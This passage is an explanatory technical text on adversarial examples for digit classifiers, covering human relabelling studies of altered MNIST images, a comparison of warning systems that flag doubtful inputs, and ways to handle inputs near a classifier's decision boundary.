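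Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new label. When every pixel could change by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded for 37% of digits and the researcher for 88%. With a limit of 0.3, the program succeeded for 21% and the researcher for 26%. A version of the program that could change a few pixels by any amount succeeded for 55%. Its successful changes affected about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

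The researchers then tested several networks on the images whose most popular label had changed. The table shows how often three of the networks gave the new label. Binary-ABS is a robust classifier that relies on generative models of the digits.

| Network | Few pixels changed | Every pixel, up to 0.3 | Every pixel, up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, limit 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
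| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The ordinary network's labels agreed with people's most often in every column. The program made only 100 images of each kind, so the last two columns are based on small numbers, and the changes in the first and last columns go beyond what the adversarially trained network was trained to withstand. Some of the images may also be ambiguous, because the most popular label did not need a majority. But Tramèr and colleagues found the same trend when they varied the limit used in adversarial training. The larger the changes a network could withstand, the less often its labels agreed with people's on these images.

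The clearest case is a network proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 images within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but it treats the original label as the right answer for every changed image. It guarantees that the boundary is at least 0.4 away from most test digits, so the boundary lies beyond images that people can read two ways and even beyond some that have clearly become another digit.

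No single limit on the size of a change avoids both kinds of error, because the smallest change that alters an image's correct label depends on the image and on the direction of the change. A well-placed stroke turns a 3 into a 5, while a much larger amount of scattered noise leaves it a 3. If the limit is small enough to exclude the stroke, the network may still misclassify the noisy image. If it is large enough to include the noise, the network has to keep labeling the image a 3 even after the stroke has made it a 5. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always puts images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

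Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and the altered digits may never occur among them. A network can then rely on features that are predictive only in MNIST. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and withstands changes of 0.4, but people don't recognise an 8 that way. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training set brought the robust networks' answers closer to people's, though the networks trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

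A test that keeps the original labels can therefore be wrong in both directions:

| People's label after the change | Network's answer | Result of the test | Judged by people's new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Changes | Error | Error |
| Changes | Changes to match | Error | Correct |
| Changes | Unchanged | Correct | Error |

If people disagree about how to label the altered image, neither label is simply right, and it makes more sense to compare the network's probabilities with the share of people who chose each label.

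### What warning systems can detect

Nobody labels a classifier's inputs while it is in use, so the software has to identify the doubtful ones itself. Weiss and colleagues compared 16 warning systems that score how suspicious each input is. They tested them on digit and clothing networks with four kinds of difficult input. The ambiguous images came from AmbiGuess, and the adversarial ones from four standard attacks. The corrupted images had changes that preserved their labels. The invalid inputs were clothing images for the digit networks and digit images for the clothing networks.

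The table shows results for digits. Each figure is the probability that a warning system gives a randomly chosen difficult input a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Warning system | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the softmax probabilities | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| The same, averaged over 20 networks | 0.97 | not tested | 0.83 | 0.84 |
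| Distance from familiar activations (MDSA) | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The first two systems measure how uncertain the network's prediction is. MDSA measures how far the network's internal activations are from those for training images of the predicted class. The last system trains an autoencoder on the training images and measures how badly it reproduces a new input. The systems that detected ambiguity best were worse at everything else, and vice versa. Results for clothing were similar, except that the autoencoder could not detect invalid inputs, because it had learned to reproduce detailed pictures of clothing and reproduced simple digits just as well.

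MDSA's score of 0.31 means that it usually scored ordinary digits as more unfamiliar than ambiguous ones. This is partly because Weiss and colleagues included ambiguous images in the training set so that they would not be unfamiliar, which gives a system that detects unfamiliar inputs no basis for flagging them. Training on ambiguous images also helps softmax entropy detect them, because the networks learned to split probability between classes for such images. After ordinary training, some of these architectures made far more confident predictions on ambiguous digits, so entropy would probably detect fewer of them.

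The results for adversarial examples also depend on the attack. An attack that stops just past the boundary leaves the top two classes almost equally probable, which the softmax entropy can detect. A stronger attack can push the probability of the wrong class close to 100%, and the entropy is then too low to flag the input. An attacker could also design changes that evade MDSA or the autoencoder, though Weiss and colleagues expect this to be much harder.

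### What to do with inputs near the boundary

One uncertainty score cannot show why an input is doubtful, but scoring both how undecided the network is and how closely the input resembles the training data can narrow down the reasons. If the network is undecided about an input that resembles its training data, the input may be ambiguous. If the input does not resemble the training data, it is more likely to be adversarial, corrupted or invalid, however confident the network is.

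How a system should respond depends on the kind of input. Weiss and colleagues recommend that it raise an alarm for an invalid input and refuse to give even a probability. An unfamiliar but valid input, like the implant in their cancer-screening example, should go to an expert, whose answer can serve as a new training label. For an ambiguous input, the system should report probabilities or decline to answer.

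Declining to answer reduces errors but leaves some cases undecided. In the bell-curve task, a classifier that abstains between −0.42 and 0.42 answers about 80% of inputs and gets 9.7% of those wrong, compared with 15.9% when it answers every input. If an attacker can move inputs by 0.5, abstaining lowers the share of all inputs answered wrongly from 30.9% to 17.8%, but another 29.2% can go unanswered. An attacker who cannot cause an error may still overload the people who handle the undecided cases. With real networks, a confidence threshold also misses some ambiguous inputs, as it did on CIFAR-10H.

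Developers can sort boundary inputs more reliably before release, when they can show the inputs to people. If people agree on the label, the boundary is in the wrong place, and the input belongs in the training set with that label. If people are divided, a single label would be misleading, so developers should train on the share of people who chose each label or leave the input out. Developers can use invalid inputs to test whether the system rejects them.

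Adversarial training needs the same check, because it gives every altered image its original label without testing whether people would still choose that label. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce images that no longer fit their labels. Showing people a sample of the altered images would reveal whether the limit on alterations is too large.
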